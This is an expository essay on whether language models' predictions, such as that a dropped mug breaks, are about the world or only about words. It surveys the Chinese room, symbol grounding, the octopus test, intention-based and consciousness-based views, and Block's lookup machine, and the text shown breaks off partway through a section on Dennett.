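# Meaning and grounding in language models: is the prediction that a dropped mug breaks about mugs or about words?

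## What is being asked about the mug

A language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text. Given the words "she dropped the mug on the tiles and it", a good one continues with "broke". Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about how to interpret this. Some hold that the program may in some sense have worked out what happens to a falling mug, and that its words are about mugs much as a person's are. Others hold that it has only reproduced patterns of written English, and that any meaning comes from the people who read the output. Much of the dispute uses the term "grounding", a loose word for whatever connects language to the world. The dispute rests on the older philosophical problem of how a thought, a sentence or a map comes to be about something else.

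Two imagined systems make the disagreement easier to handle. Both receive the sentence about the mug and both output "broke".

The pattern system stores only a very large set of associations between words, and no part of that store stands for an object such as a beaker or a floor. In the store, "dropped", "mug" and "tiles" each raise the chance that "broke" comes next and lower the chance of "sang". To continue the sentence, the system combines these weights and outputs the word with the highest score. It can do this even when the sentence is new. If "beaker" appears in much the same contexts as "mug", the two words will have similar weights, and the system will also predict "broke" for a dropped beaker.

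The model system first uses the words to set up internal states that represent objects and their properties, such as a brittle mug at about hand height above a hard floor. It then applies a learned rule about how such things change to produce a new state, in which the mug is in pieces, and picks a word that fits. It could use the same state for other continuations, about where the coffee went or whether the handle is still usable.

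A real system may fit each description only in part. The same network could model how dropped crockery behaves but rely on word patterns for tax law, or it could mix the two within a sentence.

### Why training leaves both possibilities open

The systems in dispute are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, are set by training rather than by a programmer. According to *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), a text-only language model trains on billions of words from electronic books, encyclopedias and the internet. The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière describe the procedure in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). Software cuts the text into tokens (whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector. The network uses the vectors for the text so far to compute a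 probability for every token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that did come next, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable in that context and the others less probable.

Training reduces a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual next token. If the next token is "broke" and the network gave it a probability of 0.6, the penalty is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. At a probability of 0.05, it would be about 3.0. The penalty depends only on this probability, not on mugs or on how the network arrived at the number, so a pattern system and a model system that both gave 0.6 would receive the same penalty.

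The objective may still favour one of them indirectly. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics*, points out that a function without the capacity to memorise its whole corpus has to compress the text somehow, for instance by modelling it. Language models can memorise only a small fraction of their training data, so Søgaard concludes that they must do something else. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that people can describe any one state of the world in a vast number of ways, so a network that tracks the underlying states can use fewer parameters than one that stores the wordings.

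This counts against rote storage, but much less against the pattern system, because associations between words also compress a corpus fairly well. A system could use them to compress the corpus without memorising every sentence or modelling the mug.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) includes a theorem about worlds with a finite list of states and fixed rules for which step may follow in each. According to the theorem, a sequence-generating model that gets the permitted next steps exactly right everywhere has "recovered" the world, meaning that it permits the same sequences as the world does. This follows because a sequence is permitted just when each of its steps is. The result concerns the model's output and leaves open what happens inside the model. It also requires exactness, and ordinary prose about mugs has no clear list of permitted steps for a model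 to match, because almost any word may come next.

Others try to settle the question from the opposite side by calling a language model "just" a next-token predictor, but that description leaves out what the model has learned. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, illustrate this with two systems, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both predict the next token, which doesn't explain why the baseball system is good on the no-hitters of the 1970s and poor at telling anyone how to whisk an egg. The description also leaves out post-training, in which engineers adjust the network further, for example by collecting people's preferences between pairs of answers and rewarding the network for the kind of answer they prefer.

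Both points seem right, but neither distinguishes the model system from a pattern system. Grzankowski and colleagues credit the network with a web of associations among tokens that carries syntactic and perhaps semantic structure. A rich enough pattern system would have much of that.

### Being about a mug

Suppose an engineer found an internal state in one of these networks that is present when the text mentions a mug and absent otherwise. That correlation would not settle whether the state is about mugs. Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality (it has no special connection with intending to do things). Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, illustrate it with a belief about icebergs, which has this property even though an iceberg does not.

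The modern problem comes from Franz Brentano, who wrote in 1874 that every mental phenomenon has "direction toward an object" and that "no physical phenomenon exhibits anything like it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intentionality* recounts that he was puzzled, among other things, by the fact that the object need not exist. Dropping a mug requires a mug, but a person who believes there is a mug at the back of an empty cupboard still has a belief about a mug.

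For this reason philosophers separate content from reference. Reference is the relation between a word or an internal state and the thing it picks out. Content is what the word or state conveys, and it doesn't require that the thing exist. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives the example of "Zeus", a name that has content but no bearer. Two expressions can also share a reference and differ in content. "The mug she dropped" and "her brother's wedding present" may pick out the same object but convey different things to a listener. Most philosophers think that content determines reference.

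A state that has content can be mistaken. Beliefs and sentences can be mistaken, but smoke can't, even though it carries information about fire. Many philosophers doubt that anything can represent if it can't misrepresent. It is hard to say, though, what makes a given state an error.

Dennett and Haugeland illustrate this with the coin-checker in an American vending machine. A quarter puts the device into a certain state, and it accepts the coin. Occasionally a worthless slug has the same effect, and people call that a mistake. Then someone ships the machine to Panama. For years American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboa from the same stock as the quarter, so the device accepts it too. In Panama the quarter-balboa is the right coin, and accepting an American quarter is a mistake. Nothing inside the device has changed, but its owners now want it to detect a different coin, and only their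 purposes make one acceptance correct and another a mistake.

A language model raises the same difficulty. If the text continues "and it bounced", a network that favoured "broke" has mispredicted the text. Whether it was also right or wrong about a mug depends on whether anything makes mugs, as well as text, the standard for judging its prediction.

The coin-checker has what philosophers call derived meaning, which comes from an outside interpreter. Intrinsic meaning, if there is any, does not depend on one. The distinction helps defenders of Brentano answer an obvious counterexample, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality as the mark of the mental* sets out. The sentences in a book are about things, but a book has no mind. The usual reply is that those sentences get their aboutness from the minds of author and reader, so only minds have the underived kind.

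Nearly forty years ago, Dennett and Haugeland extended the thought to a computer system that answers questions from a stored encyclopedia. Naive users might think they were talking to someone, they suggested, but the system would still be a tool, and its answers would mean something only through people's practice of using it. They called this theme persuasive but added that "it is not really an argument". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett rejected any sharp line between the two sorts of meaning on the grounds that natural selection produced the supposedly original sort.

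Learning a word from other people is different from needing them to interpret it. A child gets the word "mug" from its parents, but once it has learned the word, it can think about mugs without a parent there to interpret its thoughts. Coelho Mollo and Millière draw this distinction for language models, arguing that a network's debt to human writing does not by itself show that its states mean something only to human readers. The question is whether the network's state would be about mugs even if nobody were there to read it that way.

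### Five things called grounding

The symbol grounding problem, named by Stevan Harnad in 1990, is the worry that a machine's symbols might mean something only to its users. Writers have since used "grounding" for several different links, and Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five.

| Sense of grounding | What it links | With the mug |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and a thing in the world | The word, or an internal state, picks out actual mugs |
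| Sensorimotor | A word or symbol and representations of perception or movement in the same system | "Mug" calls up the look of a handle, the grip of a hand, the sound of china on tile |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Mug" stands in relations to "cup", "coffee" and "breakable" |
| Communicative | One speaker's use of a word and another's | Two people sort out whether "the mug" means the blue one or the chipped one |
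| Epistemic | A word and a store of information | "Mug" retrieves a shop's database entry: stoneware, 300 ml, dishwasher-safe |

Only referential grounding connects the word "mug" to mugs by itself. A stored image of a mug and a database entry are also representations, so we can ask what connects them to the world, just as we can for the word. If the answer for the image is that it resembles mugs, then the resemblance makes the connection. When two speakers settle which mug they mean, they rely on words and thoughts that already refer to mugs. Relations between words connect words only to other words, although Coelho Mollo and Millière allow an exception for terms like "and", whose whole meaning may lie in the inferences they license. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, accepts that only referential grounding, of the five kinds, bears on the problem, but denies that anyone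 has solved it for language models.

Most people who object that a language model has never seen a mug have in mind the sensorimotor sense of grounding, or sensory grounding for short. A system can have a model of a world without sensory grounding. SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968, had no camera, but it had a small model, programmed by hand, of a virtual world. It took typed English instructions and moved blocks, cones and balls about in that world, keeping track of where each block was and applying a rule that no two blocks can occupy the same place.

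The coin-checker is the reverse case, because it responds to actual metal but has no representation of what would happen to a dropped coin. CLIP, a 2021 system trained to match pictures with their captions, is a less extreme example. It links the word "mug" to images of mugs, but matching captions does not by itself require predicting what happens when a mug hits tiles.

### Four verdicts

Someone who asks whether a machine knows what a mug is may be asking any of four questions: whether it has a model of mugs and of what happens to them, whether its internal states are about mugs, whether the word "mug" refers to mugs when the machine outputs it, or whether the machine understands what it is saying or is conscious.

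Producing a word that refers to mugs is different from having an internal state that is about mugs. When a label printer in a warehouse prints "mug" on a box, the word refers to mugs, though nothing in the printer is about them. A dog that steps around a mug on the floor presumably has some state that is about the mug, but it has no word for it. A model's fit to something also doesn't determine what the model is about. The same equations describe a weight bobbing on a spring and a current oscillating in a circuit, so a simulation built on them fits both, and something besides the fit has to make it a simulation of one rather than the other.

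Søgaard counts five published positions on meaning and reference in language models. The first is that the models have syntax but no meaning, and the second is that they capture the inferential relations between words but do not refer. On the third view, a model refers because its internal structure matches the structure of the world. On the fourth, it refers because it belongs to a chain of communication, regardless of its internal structure. On the fifth, only chatbots trained on human feedback refer. Søgaard prefers to combine the third and fourth views.

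Søgaard's survey also shows how much the meaning of "has a model" can vary. He counts any broad network of concepts with recognisable relations between them as a world model, so even WordNet, a database of English word relations, qualifies. The pattern system might well qualify by that standard too. The model system has to meet a stricter requirement, that its states stand for particular objects and for how those objects change.

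Understanding and consciousness do not follow from the other three verdicts. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that certain neurons in the visual cortex represent edges without understanding edges or knowing anything about them. In a 2026 summary of their argument that language models can have content, they repeat that content does not entail a mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers likewise hold that an account of intentionality would not automatically be an account of conscious experience, such as what it is like to see the mug fall.

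A minority of philosophers derive intentionality from consciousness. On their view, we could not attribute intrinsic content to a machine without first settling whether it is conscious, and showing that it models mugs would settle neither question.

A judge who wants to know whether the two systems differ, and in which of these respects, can take the questions in this order:

1. Does the lack of senses decide the matter before any testing?
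2. If both systems always made the same predictions, would there be a difference left to find?
3. Does the system predict correctly where stored word patterns would lead it wrong?
4. Do its internal states follow the mug, and do they form one model or a heap of separate rules?
5. What, if anything, makes those states about mugs and not only about text?
6. Does the word "mug" refer when the system outputs it?
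7. What would sight, touch or action add?

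## Whether a system without senses can be ruled out in advance

A text-only language model has never seen, held or dropped a mug. Three well-known arguments seem to show that nothing in such a system could be about mugs, however good its predictions. If any of them succeeds, there is no need to test the system or look inside it. They come from the philosopher John Searle (1980), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990), and the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020). Only Harnad's argument depends on the system's lack of senses.

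### The Chinese room

Searle's target was a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote to answer questions about short stories. In one story a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story leaves out whether he ate it, but the program could use its stored representation of what usually happens in restaurants to answer that he did not.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines doing the program's work himself. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of English rules for matching Chinese characters to one another by shape. People outside pass in more characters. He follows the rules and passes characters back. Unknown to him, the characters coming in are questions about a story, and the ones he returns are answers as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand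 a word of Chinese. The argument runs:

1. A computer running a program does nothing except match and rearrange symbols by their shape.
2. A person who knows no Chinese could carry out any such program by hand and would still understand no Chinese.
3. If carrying out the program gives the person no understanding, it gives a computer none either.
4. So running a program, whatever the program, is never enough for understanding or for intentionality.

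According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle meant the argument to prove that digital computers cannot understand language or think, now or in the future.

The systems reply is that Searle's failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that a computer running the same program would fail too. He is only one part of the room, along with the rulebook and the scratch paper, and perhaps the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do every step in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. He concludes that the system can't understand it either, since it is just a part of him.

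That last inference is weak, because a part of a person can do things that the person can't. Someone's visual system works out depth from small differences between the images in her two eyes, even if she is bad at geometry. Searle adds that the Chinese part of him has only the information that one squiggle follows another, while the English part knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, but that is the point in dispute. His opponents' position is not much stronger. As he complains, their only evidence that the system understands is that it gives good answers, and whether good answers are enough is also in dispute.

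Even if Searle's argument works, it would not distinguish a system that models mugs from one that only tracks patterns in words. He applies it to Schank's program, which had a stored representation of restaurants, and holds that it also covers SHRDLU, which kept track of its blocks. The rulebook in the room could contain a list of word associations, or it could contain symbols for a mug's height and brittleness and rules for updating them as the mug falls. Searle would understand equally little in both cases. His conclusion concerns understanding and intrinsic content, so he could be right and a system could still have a working model of mugs.

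Searle accepts that machines can think, because he regards brains as machines. He thinks a man-made nervous system sufficiently like ours could think too, and he leaves open whether a system with quite different chemistry could. He denies only that running the right program is enough by itself for thinking.

### The robot reply

An obvious thought is that the room lacks contact with the world. On this view, the computer's symbols would mean something if it were inside a robot with a television camera to see the mug and an arm to catch it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, the underlying idea is that symbols get their meaning from the agent's causal relations to the things they apply to.

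Searle first remarks that anyone who makes this reply concedes that thinking takes more than handling symbols. Then he imagines the room inside the robot's head. A mug slides off the counter in front of the camera, and new Chinese characters arrive in the room. Searle looks them up and passes out others, which make the motors move the arm. The camera has only given him more symbols, and he doesn't know that there is a camera, an arm or a mug.

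This answer implies that adding senses would not solve the problem for language models. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, points out that text-only models and models with image input both process sequences of binary numbers, and may do so in very similar ways. If a text file is "only symbols", so is a photograph of a mug once a camera has digitised it. Anyone who uses Searle's reasoning to deny content to a text-only model must also deny it to the same model with a camera and to a robot that washes mugs, so they can't blame the text-only model's lack of content on its never having seen a mug.

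There is also good reason to doubt Searle's answer. Neurons represent edges without knowing it, so the ignorance of the man inside the robot doesn't show that the robot's states lack meaning. Perhaps those states are about mugs because mugs cause them and they guide the robot's arm. But if causal relations give the states their meaning, we need to know which relations suffice. A camera connects mugs to the machine through a short causal chain, while text connects them through a longer one that includes the people who have written about mugs. The absence of a camera doesn't show that the longer chain is insufficient.

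### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Harnad accepts Searle's case against pure symbol systems and offers a second illustration. Someone who speaks no language at all tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition leads to more characters, which lead to further definitions, and the search never reaches anything except characters. Cryptologists do decipher dead languages from texts alone, but they already have a language and know a good deal about the world. Harnad noted in 1990 that the whole of Chinese literature would be no more help than the dictionary, which makes his case look tailor-made for language models:

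1. A learner that receives only symbols can learn only how symbols relate to one another.
2. These relations never settle what any symbol is about.
3. So at least some symbols must connect to their objects in another way, through sensing and acting.
4. A text-only language model neither senses nor acts.
5. So its words are about nothing, except to the people who read them.

Harnad's remedy adds two kinds of nonsymbolic internal representation. An iconic representation is an analog copy of the pattern an object casts on the senses, such as the outline of a mug on the retina. By comparing icons, a creature can tell two mugs apart or judge how alike they are. It can't identify something as a mug this way, because there are too many icons and they blend into one another. To identify a mug, it needs a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that reliably distinguish mugs from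 bowls, jugs and glasses. He suggested that a neural network could learn these features by trial and error, with feedback on the right name. The word "mug" then attaches to the categorical representation.

Once some words have this kind of connection, others can gain it through definitions. A person who can recognise horses and stripes, and who hears that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can recognise a zebra the first time they see one. Harnad now calls the two routes direct and indirect grounding. The minimal grounding set is the smallest set of words that a learner must ground directly to learn the rest of a dictionary from definitions. It may contain as few as 1,000 words, according to Harnad's *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, and they are among the words that children learn earliest.

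Critics of sensory grounding often cite quarks, which nobody has perceived although many people understand the word. This example alone does little to refute Harnad, who can class it as indirect grounding. Physicists explain "quark" with words like "part" and "charge", and explain those with other words, until they reach words the student learned by seeing and handling things. But the example does show that a thought can be about something the thinker has never perceived. Harnad therefore needs a reason why the 1,000 or so basic words require a perceptual link, when a link through instruments and other people's words is enough for "quark".

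An image can't supply that reason by itself, since it is one more representation. A photograph of a white mug on a saucer is also a photograph of something white, of a piece of china and of somebody's breakfast, and the image alone doesn't settle which of these it means. Harnad conceded the general point when he proposed his remedy. He said that an icon no more means its object than the image in a camera does. On his account, the meaning is determined by what the whole system can do with mugs, including sorting them from other things, naming them and describing them.

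This is why he distinguishes two versions of the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell it from a human. T2 is purely verbal. T3 requires a robot that is also indistinguishable from a person in how it deals with the objects it talks about.

By 2025 Harnad accepted that language models pass T2, but he called it cheating. In his view, they match patterns across a huge amount of text written by people whose own words are grounded, like a student with a superhuman set of crib notes. They can't ground words directly because they lack sensorimotor equipment, and they can't ground them indirectly because they have no grounded words to start from. They can still help others ground words. A child who knows horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a chatbot, just as she could from a dictionary, because only the learner's words have to be grounded.

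The charge of cheating is about how a model produces its answers. It would apply to the pattern system, but whether it applies to a given network depends on what that network has learned, and Harnad asserts the answer without examining one. He and Searle also disagree about robots. Searle thinks that a robot run by a program has no intentionality, however well it performs in a kitchen. Harnad can resist this as long as the robot's icons are analog copies rather than symbols, because a man manipulating symbols would then be doing only part of the robot's work. This defence is much weaker for a robot whose camera outputs digital pixel values, as nearly all robot cameras now do.

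### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, start by defining meaning as a relation between linguistic form and communicative intent. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to achieve with an expression, and it concerns something outside language, such as getting a window opened. The relation, M ⊆ E × I, is the set of pairs (e, i) in which people can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. They define understanding as recovering i from e.

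Between the two comes conventional meaning, the part that stays constant across uses. "The mug is right on the edge" has one conventional meaning in English, but a speaker may use it to describe a photograph or to get somebody to move the mug. The argument is then:

1. Meaning relates expressions to intents, and these concern things outside language.
2. A system trained only to predict strings of text receives only expressions.
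3. Expressions by themselves do not carry enough signal for a learner to recover the relation.
4. So the system cannot learn meaning, and a sufficiently sensitive test would expose it.

Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and over time it learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

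The octopus manages small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's version turned out. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so it sends something B used to write in reply to similar messages: "Cool idea, great job!" A may well be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. Bender and Koller predict that the octopus would fail this test.

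They gave the bear prompt to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. In one continuation, the advice was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. In another, it was to strap the sticks to one's chest. They also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals". Its answers were seven, six, ten and five, and one continuation contained no number. They argued that no pure language model could solve this addition problem.

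That prediction was wrong. Text-only networks now complete the sum correctly before any post-training, and current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. Millière and Buckner (2026) report in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that language models converse fluently on almost any topic, reliably pass short controlled Turing tests, and match or exceed people on benchmarks of graduate-level science and advanced mathematics.

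The sum counts against Bender and Koller more directly than the bear does. By "language model" they mean a system trained only to predict strings, and they explicitly exempt systems that also learn from other data, such as photographs or labels marking which sentence follows from which. Chatbots have gone through post-training, and many have also learned from pictures, so a defender can attribute their good advice about the bear to that extra training.

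Bender and Koller also note that their conclusion would seem to be contradicted by a program that learned to translate from separate, unpaired texts in two languages and did as well as one trained on paired translations. They then suggest that accurate translation may not require understanding. One could say the same of the bear example, but anyone who gives this reply every time has abandoned the claim that a sensitive test would reveal the system's lack of understanding, and the argument then rests on its definition of meaning.

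Bender and Koller's premise about the signal in text is also doubtful. In another of their examples, a model learns from all the Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub and then has to run one. Colleagues objected that such code includes unit tests, which state what output a program should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller agree that a learner might learn the meaning of Java from these tests if its developer has equipped it to recognise and interpret them. Ordinary prose is full of similar pairs, in which one sentence says that somebody dropped something and the next reports what happened to it. The reported outcome is only more text, but so is the expected output in a unit test.

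Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail eventually because people keep saying new things, so it would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But the pattern system handles new sentences it hasn't stored, and a system that had built a model of the islands could too.

### Arguments from intention

Some philosophers define meaning in terms of intent without relying on the octopus. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain kinds of intentions, which language models cannot plausibly have. This approach goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, who in 1957 tried to explain linguistic meaning through what speakers intend. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that chatbots' outputs do have meaning, but it also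 describes the strongest form of the intent-based view, on which we can't tell which words a speaker has produced without identifying the right intentions.

An argument of this kind is about the words the network produces. It leaves open whether the network has internal states about mugs, since a system could have such states without intending to communicate.

Some philosophers doubt that meaning depends on such intentions. Strawson (2018), in *Language without communication intention*, holds that a language could exist and flourish in a community where nobody intended to communicate, although he agrees that an account of meaning needs some psychological notions. Others object that the Gricean picture is a poor description of how people talk. For example, a three-year-old who shouts "mug!" probably does not intend her father to recognise a particular intention of hers.

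Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer the worry that they over-intellectualise speech by saying that the intentions may be implicit, amounting to connections from internal representations to behaviour. A speaker intends to assert that the mug broke in the sense that her thought that it broke explains what she says. She must also latch on to the conventions of a linguistic community. Allowing implicit intentions makes the requirement easier for a child to meet, but also easier for a network. If a network has a state that represents the mug as broken, and that state explains why it outputs "broke", it has much of what an implicit intention requires. Finding out whether a network has such a state means examining its internal workings, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

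*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) provides some direct evidence on whether text carries a signal of people's intents. Kwon wrote 120 messages in which someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse. The messages came in pairs with identical endings, and only the opening indicated whether the sender wanted appreciation or criticism. Kwon then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a given fact off a network's internal states, to tell the two kinds of message apart in the model Qwen2.5-3B.

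The probe's accuracy on phrasings absent from its training data rose to 100% in the network's later layers. A classifier given only which words occurred did no better than chance. The probe still reached 99% in versions of Qwen and a Llama model that had not yet been instruction-tuned.

So predicting text had taught these networks something about what senders want. But the contrast between praise and criticism is narrow, and a probe can succeed by finding a feature of the text that correlates with the intent. Registering a person's intent is also different from having intentions of one's own. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021), a reply to Bender and Koller, grants that language models lack plans of their own and that the human operator typically supplies the intent. It objects only to picturing intent as a little person inside the head who first has thoughts and then uses a language generator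 to express them.

### Thinkers that have never sensed anything

Chalmers challenges the general claim that thinking requires having been able to sense at some point. He asks whether there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had senses or even mental imagery. An early precursor is the "floating man" of the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who comes into existence fully grown, floating in still air with his eyes covered and his limbs apart. Avicenna argues that this man would affirm that he exists, even though he feels and sees nothing. The floating man could still see if someone uncovered his eyes, so Chalmers considers an artificial system with no inputs at all. It thinks only about arithmetic, beginning with sums as simple as 1 + 1 = 2 and eventually working out a proof that the prime numbers never run out.

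A system that thinks without senses seems conceivable, and Chalmers takes that as a reason to think one is possible, unless something about the nature of thought rules it out. He considers several theories that might, including that all concepts are partly made of sensory material and that all thought depends on relations to the environment. In each case he finds good evidence that the theory is true of some concepts or thoughts, but poor evidence that it is true of all of them. For example, the concept of red may well involve the experience of colour, but the concept of two doesn't seem to involve any particular experience.

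Facts about people don't settle whether a system without senses can be ruled out in advance. Bender and Koller cite studies in which toddlers learned a new label from someone attending to the same object as they were, but not from a speaker behind a screen. They also mention Dutch children who chose to watch German television and did not pick up German. Chalmers would agree that humans need their senses, and he thinks a person born without any would very likely never come to think. But he is asking whether every possible thinker needs senses, and how children learn is little evidence about that.

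Chalmers doubts that a pure thinker could fully grasp "red", "loud" or "painful". He also doubts that it could have concepts of particular people or of substances such as water, because it has no connection to them. It could think about structure: number, cause, law, part and whole. On this account, it would have trouble thinking about mugs, which it could at best pick out by a description.

A language model receives and produces text, so Chalmers considers a thinker without senses that does the same, which he calls a pure thinker/talker. It could come to think about Barack Obama by receiving sentences about him, much as a newspaper reader does, because other people's use of the name connects it to him. It should be able to think about mugs in the same way. It would still have only a partial grasp of how a mug looks or how a warm one feels, but to work out what happens when the mug hits the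 tiles, it needs concepts like brittleness, hardness and speed, which are mostly structural. Space is a harder case because Chalmers suspects that part of our concept of it comes from perception. But he accepts that a thinker without senses could have a mathematical concept of space, which is all that mechanics needs.

None of this proves that a language model thinks, and Chalmers doesn't claim that it does. He calls his case a brisk overview rather than a decisive argument. Searle would deny that the arithmetic machine is thinking, and the thought experiment gives him no new reason to change his mind. But it does shift the burden of proof to those who hold that all thought requires senses, who now have to explain what senses contribute to the judgement that one plus one is two.

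### Whether content requires consciousness

A system might also lack content for a reason unrelated to senses. In later work, Searle held that a state has intrinsic intentionality only if it is conscious or could become so. He argued that people think of things under particular aspects. A woman may want the mug her brother gave her without wanting the heaviest mug in the house, even if they are the same mug. An observer could find the same causes and the same reaching movements whichever way she thought of the mug. Searle concluded that only the conscious point of view determines which aspect she has in mind.

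Philosophers who defend "phenomenal intentionality" go further and derive all basic content from what it is like to have an experience. They can point out that a person thinking about a mug she sees seems to know that she means the mug. She also sees the mug's surface and its front half, so causal relations alone leave several candidates for what her thought is about. If experience settles which one she means, a network without experience has no intrinsic content, however well it models mugs. This challenge is more serious than the octopus argument because no improvement in performance would bear on it.

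Unconscious states also seem to have content, which is a difficulty for the view. Searle can say that a sleeper's belief that mugs break would be conscious if she woke up and thought about it. He can't say this of the early stages of vision, which never become conscious, yet vision scientists explain some illusions by treating those stages as misrepresenting the scene. Defenders may reply that such states don't literally have content. They then have to explain how experience does, because a mug and a good hologram of one can look the same. Experience has to be more than an image, for the same reasons that the photograph was insufficient.

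Others ascribe mental states to language models without taking a stand on consciousness. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends modest ascriptions but explicitly makes no claim that the models have rich mental lives. Chalmers imagines his pure thinkers as conscious, but he notes that his argument doesn't depend on a special experience of thinking, as long as we allow that a being with no experience can think. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality deny this, so the disagreement remains. Their view also works poorly as an objection to language models in particular, because it applies equally to a robot that catches mugs.

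Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that even if a model were conscious, that wouldn't be enough for it to mean anything by its words. He imagines a person who carefully copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. The copier is conscious and draws each sign on purpose, but the signs mean nothing to him, though they may mean something to an Egyptologist. The example shows that someone can consciously produce symbols without meaning anything by them. It doesn't count against the more careful versions of phenomenal intentionality, which trace content to particular experiences, such as that of understanding a sentence, because the copier has no such experience.

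According to Krzanowski, the copier lacks commitment to a content that can be correct or incorrect for the copier himself. Krzanowski thinks that language models lack it too, because training adjusts them to make likely text more probable, without reference to truth. He allows that a sufficiently complex system might in principle acquire standards of correctness, but he sees no mechanism for this in current systems. His argument comes close to treating the training objective as a full description of the network, a mistake that Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy.

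## Whether two systems that make the same predictions can differ

Suppose the pattern system and the model system gave the same answers to every possible question about falling dishes. Someone could then object that "pattern" and "model" are two names for the same thing. Philosophers have argued about this kind of case for decades, mostly in discussions of intelligence and belief.

### A machine that looks up every answer

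The philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that can hold a sensible conversation by lookup alone. He starts from a Turing test that lasts an hour. English has a finite number of words and people can type only so many of them in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite too. A huge team of programmers picks out every conversation in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and records them all on tape. The machine then works as follows:

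1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence.
4. This continues until the hour is up.

The machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge types, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, which produces brilliant moves but takes no skill at chess.

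Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. On this view, two systems could agree in everything they do and would do, even though only one of them is intelligent. Block doesn't require an intelligent system to work as people do, and he would count Martians who behaved like us as intelligent even if their psychology were quite different. He needs only one example of sensible answers produced without intelligence, and the lookup machine seems to be one.

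The obvious objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. Block cites an estimate of 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical twenty-word sentences and supposes that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives 10<sup>1500</sup> possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and that a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim.

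An opponent could amend the definition of intelligence to mean giving sensible answers without a search that grows exponentially. Block seems right that this concedes psychologism, because the new condition concerns the inner process. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, the machine is not an example of intelligent behaviour without intelligence.

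### Beliefs as patterns in behaviour

Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour. Its desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are the views that would have to be true for those actions to succeed. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024), it does not directly matter on this view whether the system has internal states of a particular kind. The view's best-known defenders are Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett.

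Dennett uses "intentional stance" to mean predicting what something will do from its beliefs and desires. If somebody throws a brick at you, a bystander who knows nothing about your neurons can predict that you will duck. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett asks when such a pattern is really there. He considers a picture made of 900 black or white dots, which takes 900 bits to describe dot by dot. If the picture shows five black bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions is much shorter. On his account, a pattern exists in data if some description is more efficient than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone has found that description. He argues that beliefs are real because attributing them gives a very compact description of behaviour.

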